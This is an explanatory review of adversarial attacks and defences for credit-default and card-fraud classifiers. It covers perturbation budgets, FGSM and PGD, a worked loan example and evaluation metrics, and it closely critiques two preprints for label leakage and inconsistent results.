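# Adversarial robustness of credit, fraud and trading models under small perturbation budgets

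## Perturbation budgets, attacks and measures of damage

Adversarial robustness is the extent to which a machine-learning model keeps its accuracy when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Modern research on it grew out of image recognition, where changes too faint to see can make a model mislabel an image. Lenders, card issuers and trading firms face a similar problem because other people supply part of the data their models use. A loan applicant enters an income, a thief with a stolen card number chooses the amount and the shop, and a trader's orders enter the market data that a rival's model uses to forecast the next price. Researchers test such models by changing the inputs within a fixed limit and measuring how far the predictions degrade. Each deliberate change is a perturbation, the limit is the perturbation budget, written as ε, and a changed input that makes the model err is an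 adversarial example.

Most of the financial studies attack either credit-default or fraud classifiers. A credit-default model takes one row of numbers and categories per loan (income, debts, amount, term, purpose, credit history) and estimates the probability that the borrower will default. The lender compares that probability with a cut-off or uses it to set the interest rate. A fraud model estimates the probability that a single card transaction is fraudulent from fields such as amount, merchant category, time and device, and the issuer blocks or reviews transactions that score too high.

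A loan applicant can save money by lowering the risk that a model predicts. The neural network in *Robust Classification of Financial Risk* (2018) uses 44 continuous and 6 discrete fields to predict which of seven grades Lending Club, an American online lending platform, would give a loan. Moving to the next grade can change the interest rate by 2–5%. If those are percentage points, the move is worth $240 to $600 in the first year of a $12,000 loan. Neither an applicant nor a fraudster who wants a purchase to look ordinary can rewrite the whole record. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on financial classifiers, separates mutable features, which an attacker reports or influences, from credit-bureau records, account history and the platform's own risk scores.

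### The budget and the two standard attacks

Write a record as a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d). In most of these studies the budget is an L-infinity limit, which allows any altered record x′ such that

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every field i.

The L-infinity norm measures a change by its largest component, so the permitted records form a box centred on the original, and all the fields may change at once, each by up to ε. If an attack moves a record outside the box, the projection, written Π, returns it to the box. This projection is done by clipping, which moves any field that has changed by more than ε back to the edge of its permitted range and leaves the others unchanged.

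Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the true outcome y. Its gradient ∇ₓL lists how fast the loss rises as each input field increases. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so it moves each field that affects the loss by ε in the direction that raises the loss, however weak the effect. The attack requires one gradient calculation.

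Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

where α is the step size. The starting point may be the original record or a random point in the box. For five test images they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points each and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which led them to conjecture that no other attack relying on gradients would do much worse damage. That evidence concerns networks for handwritten digits and small photographs. Financial studies have borrowed the method with settings of their own: Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, takes ten steps of α = 0.01 within ε = 0.05.

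### One step by hand

A model with two fields is enough to follow the arithmetic. The weights here are invented, but the scaling comes from the Lending Club loans in Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*. Annual income there has a mean of $74,203 and a standard deviation of $61,638. The debt-to-income ratio, monthly debt payments as a percentage of monthly income, has a mean of 17.37 and a standard deviation of 18.02. To standardise a field, subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation. An applicant with an income of $43,384 and a debt ratio of 35.39 becomes x = (−0.5, 1.0). Let the predicted probability of default be

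p = σ(−0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ − 2.35), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The sum in the brackets is −1.35 and p is 20.6%. A lender with a cut-off of 20% refuses the loan.

Suppose this applicant would default, so y = 1. For logistic regression the gradient of the loss is (p − y) times the weights, which gives (0.206 − 1) × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.635, −0.476). The gradient is positive for income and negative for the debt ratio, so the attack raises income and lowers the debt ratio. With α = 0.01 the first PGD step lands on (−0.49, 0.99), which is inside the box of ε = 0.05, so the projection changes nothing. The sum falls to −1.364 and p to 20.4%. This step raises income by $616 and lowers the debt ratio by 0.18 points. The third step brings p down to 19.9%, and the loan is approved. The fifth reaches the corner of the box, at $46,466 and 34.49, where p is 19.5%. A sixth step would leave the box, and the projection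 would return it to the same corner.

FGSM reaches that corner in one step. The gradient's signs never change in a logistic model, so Goodfellow and colleagues call FGSM exact there, and PGD can only match it. PGD's extra computation is worthwhile on models whose gradient changes direction from one point to the next, especially neural networks.

The attack shifted the sum by ε times the total of the absolute weights, 0.05 × (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.07. With n fields of average absolute weight m, the shift is εmn, so it grows with the number of fields at a fixed ε. Fifty fields with an average weight of 0.7 would shift the sum by 1.75 and take this applicant from 20.6% to 4.3%. Two studies that both report ε = 0.05 therefore ran quite different attacks if one allowed changes to fifty fields and the other to four.

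### What ε is worth in dollars

The meaning of ε depends on how the researchers scaled the data. If they standardised it, ε is a fraction of a standard deviation. The other common choice, min-max scaling, subtracts each field's smallest value and divides by its range, so the field runs from 0 to 1 and ε is a fraction of the range. The table converts both kinds of ε into ordinary units for the four numerical fields that Niewzwaag and colleagues treat as mutable.

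| Field | Standard deviation | Raw maximum | ε = 0.05, standardised | ε = 0.1, min-max with raw maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $61,638 | $8,706,582 | $3,082 | $870,658 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 18.02 points | 9,999 points | 0.90 points | 1,000 points |
| Revolving balance (card and similar debt) | $20,592 | $1,743,266 | $1,030 | $174,327 |
| Share of revolving credit in use | 24.45 points | 892.3 points | 1.22 points | 89.2 points |

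An applicant earning the median income of $64,000 might well overstate it by $3,082, or about 5%. Overstating it by $870,658 would mean claiming to earn $934,658. The middle half of applicants earn between $45,000 and $90,000, and min-max scaling with the raw maximum compresses that range to a width of about 0.005, roughly a nineteenth of the budget. The problem is worse for the debt ratio, where a value of 9,999 looks like a filler code and a single such entry stretches the scale for every applicant.

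Niewzwaag and colleagues use min-max scaling with ε = 0.1, but they removed implausible values first, which shrinks the budget. The size of the budget depends on the cut-offs they used, and the paper doesn't give these for income or the debt ratio. If the highest remaining income were $1 million, ε = 0.1 would be $100,000. If it were $250,000, ε = 0.1 would be $25,000, still 39% of the median income. A debt ratio capped at 50 would give a budget of 5 points, against a median ratio of 16.91.

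Standardised budgets also depend on outliers, though less strongly. A bell-shaped variable with the same quartiles as income would have a standard deviation of about $33,400, so a researcher who trimmed the long upper tail could nearly halve the dollar value of ε = 0.05, to about $1,670. For the debt ratio, the same calculation reduces the budget from 0.90 points to 0.43.

Papers give little justification for their choice of ε. Baviskar describes 0.05 as consistent with earlier work on tabular data. Niewzwaag and colleagues tried five values and kept the middle one, 0.1, because it degraded the predictions without making the model collapse. That procedure bases the budget on the model's response and does not establish whether an applicant could make the change without being caught.

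### Why a loan record is not a picture

For images, ε can be based on the precision with which pictures are stored. Goodfellow and colleagues note that digital pictures often use 8 bits per pixel and so discard any difference below 1/255 of the range. Their best-known example uses ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest bit, and a classifier has no good reason to react to a change that small. All pixels share one unit, and a viewer can confirm that the picture looks the same.

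Tabular data has no smallest unit of change that applies to every feature, and it is unclear which changes are imperceptible. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, give the example of a bank-loan file that mixes a skewed income, categories such as marital status and employment type, and fields left blank. For income, the closest thing to a smallest unit is the precision with which people report it. Quartiles of exactly $45,000, $64,000 and $90,000 suggest that applicants round to the nearest thousand, and $1,000 of income is a standardised ε of 0.016. Categories have no equivalent figure. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, ask whether changing an amount from $200 to $201 or a device from Android to iPhone is imperceptible. They also doubt that imperceptibility matters, since a fraudster who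 gets $2,000 past the detector instead of $200 benefits even if the change is visible. They would limit the attacker by cost instead of distance.

Small perturbations can also produce invalid values in categorical features. Programmers usually give each category its own column, set to 1 if the category applies and 0 if it does not. Perturbing these columns by 0.1 can turn a home improvement loan into one that is 0.9 home improvement and 0.1 medical bills, which no application form allows.

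Fields also depend on one another. In the worked example, PGD changed two related fields independently, raising the income to $46,466 and lowering the debt ratio to 34.49. With the debts unchanged, that income implies a ratio of 33.04, so the altered record implies that monthly debt payments rose from $1,279 to $1,335. A rule that every valid record obeys, such as the one linking income, debt payments and debt ratio, is a domain constraint. An adversarial example is feasible if it satisfies all the constraints under test.

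A changed prediction is not always an error. A slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but a small change to a credit application can change the correct decision. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 papers, points out that changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one field and may rightly lead to a refusal. Researchers usually assume that the true outcome stays the same when the input changes. This holds when an applicant lies about income, because the lie doesn't change their finances, but it fails when the applicant actually takes a second job or pays off a card.

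### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attack has full access to the model's parameters, which FGSM and PGD need to calculate gradients. A black-box attack works without that access. Dyrmishi and colleagues divide black-box attacks into those that send the model many queries and learn from its outputs, and those that craft adversarial examples on a substitute model in the hope that they will also fool the real one. Grey-box attacks use partial knowledge of the model. White-box tests are reasonable as a worst case, as He and colleagues argue, but a loan applicant sees only a decision and perhaps an interest rate. White-box tests also have a technical limit, because gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees and remain a common choice in production, have no gradient for PGD to follow, as Zeng and colleagues observe.

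The attacker's aim matters just as much. An untargeted attack seeks any wrong answer, while a targeted one seeks a particular answer t. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the targeted form of FGSM as

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, t)),

which moves towards the chosen answer instead of away from the true one. With only two classes the formulas produce the same change for any given record, since the only wrong answer is the opposite one. The practical difference lies in which records the researcher attacks. He and colleagues illustrate the untargeted case with a low-risk borrower whom the altered model output places in the medium- or high-risk class. No borrower would go to any trouble for that result.

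The logistic example shows how much this inflates the damage. For a reliable payer with the same file, y = 0 and the gradient signs reverse, so an untargeted attack lowers the stated income and raises the debts. Defaulters' sums fall by 0.07 and payers' sums rise by 0.07, which narrows the gap between the groups by 0.14. If only would-be defaulters manipulate their files, the gap narrows by 0.07. In a linear model, an untargeted test at ε therefore harms the ranking as much as a test at 2ε in which only defaulters manipulate their files. Among the studies already mentioned, Baviskar runs untargeted attacks, while Niewzwaag and colleagues push loans that went bad towards the "fully paid" class.

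### Adversarial training

The standard defence is to train on adversarial examples as well as ordinary data. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each digit image and the loss on its FGSM version, regenerating the FGSM versions as the model changed. The error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues put the idea in general form:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

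where θ stands for the model's parameters, δ for the perturbation, S for the set of allowed perturbations and E for the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack. The outer minimisation is training against the worst that the attack finds. With PGD as the inner attack, their best network for digits kept an accuracy above 89% against the strongest attacks they tried, and their network for small colour photographs kept 46%.

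Any protection covers only the perturbations in S. A lender that trains its model against ε = 0.05 in standardised units has prepared it for applicants who lie about their income by up to $3,082, but has no assurance about a lie of $10,000.

### Measures of damage

Default or fraud is the positive class here. Recall is the share of positives that the model flags at a given cut-off, and the false negative rate, 1 − recall, is the share it misses. Precision is the share of flagged records that are positive. Of these measures, the false negative rate is closest to what a fraudster hopes to raise, but it counts cases, not money. In the simulated card data of *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026), frauds make up 0.39% of test transactions but 2.9% of the dollars, because the average fraud is about $527 and the average honest purchase about $68. Many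 papers also report an attack success rate, the share of altered records that the model gets wrong. Dyrmishi and colleagues caution that this rate equals one minus the accuracy under attack only if the attack started from records that the model had classified correctly.

ROC AUC, which needs no cut-off, is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Attacks can push it below chance because the researcher uses the true outcomes to move each record's score in the wrong direction. Niewzwaag and colleagues ran a preliminary test in which every field could be changed. ROC AUC was 0.904 on clean data, and PGD lowered it to 0.86 at ε = 0.02, 0.74 at 0.1, 0.36 at 0.2 and 0.07 at 0.4. FGSM did equal damage at the smallest budget but less than PGD as the budget grew, with ROC AUC at 0.57 at ε = 0.2 and 0.18 at 0.4. Accuracy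 under PGD was still 0.60 at the largest budget, even though the ranking was almost completely reversed.

Accuracy is a poor measure of performance on rare events. On card data with 0.17% fraud, a model that approves everything is 99.83% accurate. ROC AUC can also make a detector look better than it is. On the same data, a detector that catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest purchases would flag 136 frauds and 998 honest purchases among 100,000 transactions, a precision of 12%. PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, makes such problems easier to see. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) recommended the curve for data with few positives. The chance level of PR-AUC equals the share of positives, so a score of 0.20 is no better than chance on loans with a 20% default rate but more than a hundred times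 chance on the card data.

Zeng and colleagues choose PR-AUC as their main measure because fraud is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that rarity alone does not justify the choice. ROC AUC counts all false positives equally, whereas PR-AUC gives more weight to those near the top of the ranking. PR-AUC therefore suits an issuer whose staff can review only the few hundred most suspicious payments a day, but is less suitable for a lender if one missed default costs far more than several needless refusals.

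Calibration is separate from ranking, because scores can rank borrowers correctly and still be wrong as probabilities. Expected calibration error is calculated by sorting records into bins by predicted probability, then averaging the gaps between each bin's average prediction and its actual outcome rate, weighted by bin size. A bin with an average prediction of 10% and a default rate of 14% has a gap of 0.04. A manipulation that lowered every score by the same amount would leave ROC AUC unchanged but could still cause a lender to badly misprice its loans.

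Expected loss turns the probability into money:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

Loss given default is the fraction of the debt that the lender never recovers, and exposure at default is the amount outstanding. On a $12,000 exposure with a 60% loss given default, the applicant in the worked example has an expected loss of $1,482 before the attack and $1,402 after it. The borrower is no safer, so the $80 difference is an error in the lender's books. Successful deception by borrowers lowers the expected loss computed from the model's scores. If a study reports that expected loss rose under attack, the attack must have raised the predicted default probabilities of some borrowers, which is the opposite of what an applicant wants.

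### The public datasets

Banks seldom release their records, and the same five datasets return again and again.

| Dataset | Contents | Records | Share of positives | Readable fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | Real loans from an online platform | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | Most |
| Prosper | Real loans from a rival platform | About 3,900 per test fold | About 26% | Most |
| IEEE-CIS | Real online card payments over about six months | 590,540 | 3.5% | Few |
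| European card data | Real card payments from two days in September 2013 | 284,807 | 0.17% | Amount and time |
| Sparkov | Simulated card purchases | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | All |

The counts come from Zeng and colleagues, except for Prosper, where the default share follows from the precision and recall that Niewzwaag and colleagues report. Papers use different versions of the same dataset, and the Lending Club subset used for the dollar conversions above has 396,030 loans. *FDB* (Grover, Li and colleagues, 2022), a collection of fraud datasets, lists the Sparkov fraud rate as 5.70%. That is about ten times too high, since the training portion has 7,506 frauds in 1,296,675 transactions, or 0.58%. Using the listed rate as the chance level of PR-AUC would make models tested on Sparkov look worse than they are.

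Privacy protections also make budgets harder to interpret. The publishers of the European data replaced every field except time and amount with principal components, which are blends of the original columns. A perturbation of 0.1 in one of these components has no dollar value, and nobody can say what a thief would have to do to cause it. Most of the IEEE-CIS columns are anonymous too, so in these two sets of real card payments, ε converts into money for the transaction amount and little else. Sparkov's fields all have clear meanings, but a program generated both the customers and the frauds. The two loan datasets describe real people and have several fields where ε converts into money, including income and revolving balance.

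## Two credit-default studies with fixed budgets of 0.05 and 0.1

Baviskar, an independent researcher, released two preprints on credit-default models in December 2025. The first, whose PGD settings served as an example above, attacks a small neural network at ε = 0.05 and expresses the damage as expected loss. The second, *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (2025), attacks tree models at ε = 0.1 and compares loans made in calm and turbulent markets. In both, Baviskar proposes that changes in a model's explanations could warn a lender of an attack before the predictions deteriorate.

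### A neural network at ε = 0.05

The network has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, and takes standardised numerical inputs. Baviskar ran untargeted white-box FGSM and PGD attacks on it. In the results below, the Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). The 95% value at risk is the loss the portfolio exceeds in 5% of cases. The last two rows are in notional units of money.

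| Measure | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.7350 | 0.6584 | 0.6575 |
| Accuracy | 0.813 | 0.756 | 0.743 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.081 |
| Brier score | 0.182 | 0.199 | 0.217 |
| Expected loss | 15,071 | 15,833 | 15,841 |
| 95% value at risk | 37,376 | 37,912 | 38,141 |

Baviskar reports that PGD reduced ROC AUC by about 10.6%. That percentage is measured from zero, but ranking borrowers at random already gives an AUC of 0.5. The network started 0.235 above that level and lost 0.0775, or about a third of its advantage over random ranking. PGD lowered AUC barely more than FGSM did. Because a single FGSM step is already the strongest attack on a linear model within a given budget, the similar results suggest that the network is close to linear under perturbations this small.

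In a sweep over budgets, ROC AUC is about 0.712 at ε = 0.01, 0.6575 at 0.05 and about 0.56 at 0.10. Per 0.01 of budget, it falls by 0.023 up to ε = 0.01, by about 0.014 between 0.01 and 0.05, and by about 0.020 from 0.05 to 0.10. Baviskar sees a sharper collapse from 0.05 onwards, but the decline is steepest before 0.01 and two of the attacked values are rounded, so the sweep is weak evidence for a breaking point at 0.05.

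Because the attack is untargeted, it also pushes reliable borrowers towards rejection. If the network is nearly linear, the factor of two from the logistic example applies, and defaulters misreporting their data within ε = 0.05 would reduce ROC AUC about as much as the untargeted attack does at ε = 0.025. Interpolating in the sweep gives an AUC of about 0.69 at that budget, so the drop would be roughly 0.04 instead of 0.08.

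None of these results can be converted into dollars, because Baviskar doesn't name the dataset or give its size, default rate or fields. The paper also doesn't say how many fields were altered. Baviskar's threat model forbids changes to audited fields such as date of birth, but the description of the attack makes the step that would enforce this optional, and the paper doesn't list the locked fields. The abstract also mentions fraud-detection data, but the paper reports no results for it. Baviskar reports that the confidence intervals for clean and attacked ROC AUC do not overlap, but doesn't give the intervals.

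### The gain from adversarial training

Baviskar then retrained the network on PGD examples. ROC AUC under attack rose from 0.658 to 0.666, recovering about a tenth of the loss caused by the attack. It also rose by 0.008 on clean data, from 0.735 to 0.743, so the attack still lowers the score by 0.077, almost exactly as much as before retraining. A change of 0.008 could come from a different random start, and Baviskar reports no repeated runs to check this.

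Calibration improved much more, with the expected calibration error under attack falling from 0.081 to about 0.03, below the original network's error on clean data. A lender that uses the probabilities to set interest rates would value that, even though the ranking was no better protected. The results are nearly the reverse of the abstract's description, in which the defence recovers a substantial amount of the lost utility with a minor loss of calibration.

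### What the expected-loss figure measures

The 5% rise in expected loss is the paper's main economic result. Baviskar computes expected loss from the model's predicted probabilities, which are based on the altered records when the model is under attack. The attack doesn't change the borrowers, their debts or their eventual defaults, so the 5% is a rise in forecast losses rather than money a lender has lost.

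The forecast rises because most borrowers repay. Suppose 100 applicants match the one in the worked example, each with a predicted default probability of 20.6%, and 20 of them will default. At ε = 0.05, an untargeted attack raises the predicted probability to 21.8% for the 80 who will repay and lowers it to 19.5% for the 20 who will default. The average rises to 21.3%, and with equal loans the expected loss rises by 3.4%. If only the defaulters alter their files to look safer, the average falls to 20.4% and the expected loss falls by 1.1%. If all 100 applicants do so, the expected loss falls by 5.4%.

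Niewzwaag and colleagues found the same contrast on Lending Club loans. A logistic regression predicted 17,232 defaults on the unaltered data, 15,947 under their targeted PGD attack, and 18,696 under noise that set random fields to their extreme values.

To estimate the money lost to an attack, a researcher would fix a cut-off, then add up the actual losses on loans approved only because of the attack and the interest forgone on good borrowers refused because of it. Baviskar defines a total cost of this kind, with one price per missed default and another per needless refusal, and reports that it rises under attack, but gives neither the prices nor the totals. The paper's formula for the best cut-off is also reversed. If a missed default costs five times as much as a needless refusal, a lender should refuse anyone whose default probability exceeds one in six, or 17%, but the printed formula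 gives 83%.

### The sources for 0.05

To support ε = 0.05, Baviskar cites two papers as earlier work on tabular data. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015; published at a conference in 2016) uses 784-pixel images of the handwritten digits 2 and 6. It sets no budget of 0.05, because its attack on tree models searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The only budget in its experiments limits the number of pixels that may change during training to 28. The second paper, by Chen and colleagues (2020), has a title about distributional shift, which is a change in the data themselves rather than a deliberate attack.

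Another reference, on adversarial examples in tabular data, has "xxxxx" where its preprint number should end. Both preprints cite a 2021 article by Bastani and colleagues on the security of credit models, but give it different titles. Readers can't use these citations to find out why 0.05 is a plausible size for a loan applicant's lie.

### Calm and stressed markets at ε = 0.1

Baviskar's second preprint uses real Lending Club loans made in 2014 and 2015. Baviskar grouped them by the VIX, an index of the volatility that options traders expect in US stocks, labeling loans calm if the VIX was below 15 and stressed if it was above 20, and discarding those in between. Baviskar then trained a separate model for each group with LightGBM, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees. The attack was PGD with ten steps at ε = 0.1, on 2,000 test loans per group.

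| | Calm | Stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Loans in the group | 166,027 | 100,976 |
| Default rate | 17.4% | 18.2% |
| ROC AUC, clean | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| ROC AUC, attacked | 0.9554 | 0.9123 |
| Accuracy, clean | 0.9985 | 0.9970 |
| Accuracy, attacked | 0.5940 | 0.6155 |
| Expected loss per loan, clean | $157.12 | $161.80 |
| Expected loss per loan, attacked | $491.03 | $481.85 |

The headline result is what Baviskar calls the Risk Amplification Factor (RAF):

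RAF = (loss of ROC AUC in stressed markets) / (loss of ROC AUC in calm markets) = 0.0877 / 0.0446 = 1.97

Baviskar concludes from this that economic stress nearly doubles the harm an attack can do, and that lenders should test robustness separately for good and bad economic times.

### A clean score of 1.0000

Credit models do not achieve a perfect ranking with what a lender knows on the day of the application, because people lose jobs and fall ill afterwards. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, assembled 19 public default datasets and removed every field that a lender could not have known at that point. On the three tables labelled as coming from Lending Club, their two baseline models scored between 0.62 and 0.70. The highest score on any of the 19 datasets was 0.952, for bankruptcies of Polish companies. Even after the attack, both of Baviskar's models rank Lending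 Club borrowers far better than those baselines do on clean data. (The clean 0.904 of Niewzwaag and colleagues is also well above that range, so it makes a poor yardstick.)

The likely cause is label leakage, which occurs when the inputs include information that gives away the outcome and would not be available when the decision is made. Lending Club's public file mixes application data with columns that the platform filled in later. One of them, "recoveries", is the gross amount recovered after charge-off, when the lender writes the loan off as a loss, according to the field descriptions on RDocumentation. Any positive value therefore identifies a default. Total payments are nearly as revealing, since a borrower who has repaid everything has paid more than the amount borrowed.

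Other researchers recognize these columns as leaks. *Credit risk prediction in an imbalanced social lending environment* (2018), which analyzes the platform's loans, lists thirteen fields removed for this reason, including recoveries, outstanding principal, total payment and last payment amount. *The Challenger* (2025) also excludes everything recorded after the loan was issued. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) notes that including the total payments column makes accuracies in the high 90% range possible. Baviskar's clean accuracies, 99.85% and 99.70%, are in that range.

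Liashkov and colleagues found 31 columns recorded after the lending decision in loan data from Bondora, a platform with borrowers in Estonia, Finland and Spain. Only one had a ROC AUC above 0.95 by itself, but the other 30 together reached 1.000, compared with 0.768 for the fields known at application. A researcher who screens columns one at a time for suspiciously good predictors would therefore keep nearly all the leaks. Some leaks are even harder to spot. In a file of American small-business loans, the recorded term was a multiple of 12 months for loans that ran their full course. Loans with such a term defaulted 3.6% of the time, while the rest defaulted 87.7% of the time.

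Baviskar's preprint doesn't list the fields in the Lending Club models, so leakage is an inference, though a strong one. Baviskar attributes the perfect score to the "high separability" of the sampled features and treats it as a control, reasoning that both models start equal, so any later difference must come from the attack. But two models can both have perfect scores and still differ, and these did on the other clean measures. The stressed-market model made six errors in 2,000, against three for the calm-market model, and its Brier score was 0.0023, against 0.0013.

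Leakage may also make the attack unrealistic. The lender records recoveries and payments itself, months or years after approving the loan. If the attack worked by altering those columns, the losses of 0.045 and 0.088 come from a manipulation that no applicant could carry out.

### Gradients on a staircase

Tree models have no gradient for PGD to follow because each tree compares fields with fixed thresholds. A tree's prediction stays constant while a field moves between neighbouring thresholds and jumps when the field crosses one. Kantchelian and colleagues rely on these constant intervals in their search.

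Baviskar estimates the gradient by finite differences, raising one field at a time by 0.0001 and dividing the change in the prediction by 0.0001. Unless a threshold lies within that interval, the estimate is exactly zero and PGD leaves the field unchanged. By default, LightGBM uses at most 254 thresholds per field, so for a field spread evenly between 0 and 1, a step of 0.0001 would cross a threshold at most 2.5% of the time. PGD would never change most fields of most records, so the result depends heavily on which records lie just below a threshold.

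Yet accuracy fell by about 40 points. Leaked columns are one possible explanation. Recoveries are exactly zero for every borrower who repaid, so a tree that uses the column can place its threshold just above zero. The small step used to estimate the gradient then crosses that threshold, which makes the estimate enormous, and PGD raises the field. The model now treats a borrower who repaid as one whose loan the lender has written off. Baviskar does not say how the fields were scaled. If they were unscaled, ε = 0.1 would let the attack add ten cents of recoveries, which could be enough to cross the threshold.

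The error rates are consistent with this account. Under attack, the calm-market model missed only 2.3% of defaulters at a cut-off of 0.5 but wrongly flagged 49.9% of borrowers who repaid.

### An impossible miss rate

Baviskar also reports the share of defaults that each model misses at three cut-offs, defined as percentiles of predicted risk. The "conservative" cut-off flags the riskiest 10% of loans. The calm test sample has 2,000 loans, of which 17.4%, or 348, defaulted. With only 200 loans flagged, even a perfect model would miss 148 defaults, or 42.5%, but Baviskar reports a miss rate of 2.9%.

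The clean figures make sense if the cut-offs are probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.5 instead of percentiles. Three missed defaults out of 348 is 0.9%, the reported rate at the middle cut-off, and three errors in 2,000 gives the reported accuracy of 0.9985. The table shows counts reconstructed from the percentages, with the number before the attack first.

| Definition in the preprint | Lowest possible miss rate, calm | Reported clean miss rate, calm | Missed defaults, calm (of 348) | Missed defaults, stressed (of 364) |
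|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the top 10% | 42.5% | 2.9% | 10 → 25 | 20 → 35 |
| Flag the top 5% | 71.3% | 4.3% | 15 → 30 | 27 → 44 |
| Flag the top 50% | 0% | 0.9% | 3 → 8 | 6 → 21 |

Baviskar emphasises the last row, where the miss rate rises almost three times as much in stressed markets. That comparison is based on 15 additional missed defaults against 5. In the first row, both models miss 15 more, which is a slightly smaller share of defaults in stressed markets. In the second row, they miss 17 and 15 more. The pattern appears clearly at only one threshold, although Baviskar describes it as consistent across thresholds.

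The same counts explain why expected loss rose by a factor of 3.1 in the calm sample and 3.0 in the stressed sample. The share of borrowers whom the model predicted would default went from about 17% to 58% in the calm sample and from 18% to 53% in the stressed one. Nearly all of the extra $334 per loan in calm markets comes from good borrowers whom the model wrongly predicted would default. Baviskar attributes the increase to missed defaults, but a missed default has a low predicted probability and so reduces expected loss. The 95% value at risk did not move, because more than 5% of the clean predictions were already close to certain default, which put the measure near its maximum.

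The dollar amounts for clean data are odd as well. An expected loss of $157 at a default rate of 17.4% implies that each default costs about $900, while the average loan in Niewzwaag and colleagues' Lending Club subset is $14,114. Baviskar gives neither the loss given default nor the exposures behind the calculation.

### How far to trust the ratio of 1.97

The ratio exceeds 1 for ROC AUC but is below 1 for accuracy and expected loss. Accuracy fell by 0.405 in calm markets and 0.382 in stressed ones, so the RAF formula gives 0.94. Expected loss rose by 212.5% in calm markets and 197.8% in stressed ones, and the formula gives 0.96 when applied to the dollar increase. Baviskar attributes the similar dollar amounts to offsetting factors and still presents the results as consistent evidence of amplification.

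Baviskar reports no confidence interval for the ratio. A standard formula for the sampling error of ROC AUC, applied to 2,000 loans per group, gives standard errors of about 0.008 and 0.010 for the two attacked scores. The resulting 95% confidence interval for the ratio is roughly 1.3 to 3.0. Random selection of test loans therefore probably does not explain the whole difference, but the interval does not include variation from retraining the two models.

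The larger uncertainty comes from training. The preprint's diagram describes identical models facing identical attacks in both regimes, but Baviskar trained one model on about 133,000 calm-market loans and another on about 81,000 stressed-market loans. Different data produce different thresholds, and the finite-difference attack is unusually sensitive to where the thresholds lie. With only one model per regime, we can't tell how much the loss of ROC AUC varies between any two models. Baviskar mentions consistent results over multiple runs but doesn't report them.

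A fairer design would train one model and attack it on both groups of loans, or train both models on samples of equal size with many random seeds. Randomly splitting the calm loans into two halves would provide a placebo test. If the ratio between the halves was often near 2, the original result could have arisen without any effect from the VIX.

Even a reliable ratio would provide little evidence about recessions, because the United States had none in 2014 or 2015 and the default rates of the two groups differ by less than a percentage point. The VIX reading is from the time of the loan, while the borrower's ability to repay depends on the following three to five years. Baviskar calls 1.97 a lower bound because stronger attacks exist, but a stronger attack would increase both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio could rise or fall.

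### Explanation stability as an early warning

Lenders often have to explain a model's decisions, and many do so with SHAP values, which split a prediction into a contribution from each field. A field's contribution is the change in the prediction when its value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the fields could become known. Baviskar calculates the contributions before and after an attack and compares them using cosine similarity and rank correlation. Cosine similarity equals 1 if the contributions keep the same proportions, and rank correlation equals 1 if the fields keep the same order of importance.

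In the neural-network study, Baviskar reports that both measures fall under attack, often before ROC AUC declines, so they could serve as an early warning. The paper gives no values for either. The Lending Club study adds a language model's rating of how well the two explanations agree and averages the three components into a Semantic Robustness Index, which was 0.90 in calm markets and 0.68 in stressed ones. Baviskar suggests closer monitoring below 0.75, manual review below 0.65 and withdrawal of the model below 0.50, but gives no evidence for these thresholds. The language model is given a verbal version of the same SHAP values, so its agreement with the other two components adds little independent support.

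The 24.4% fall in the index and the 8.77% fall in ROC AUC, cited as evidence that the index gives an early warning, come from different comparisons. The index figure compares calm with stressed markets, both under attack, while the ROC AUC figure compares clean with attacked data in stressed markets. Between calm and stressed markets under attack, ROC AUC differs by 4.5%. Between clean and attacked data in stressed markets, the index falls by 32%, since an unaltered explanation agrees perfectly with itself. The index changes more in both comparisons, but the two scales have no common unit, and a larger fall does not show that the index falls earlier.

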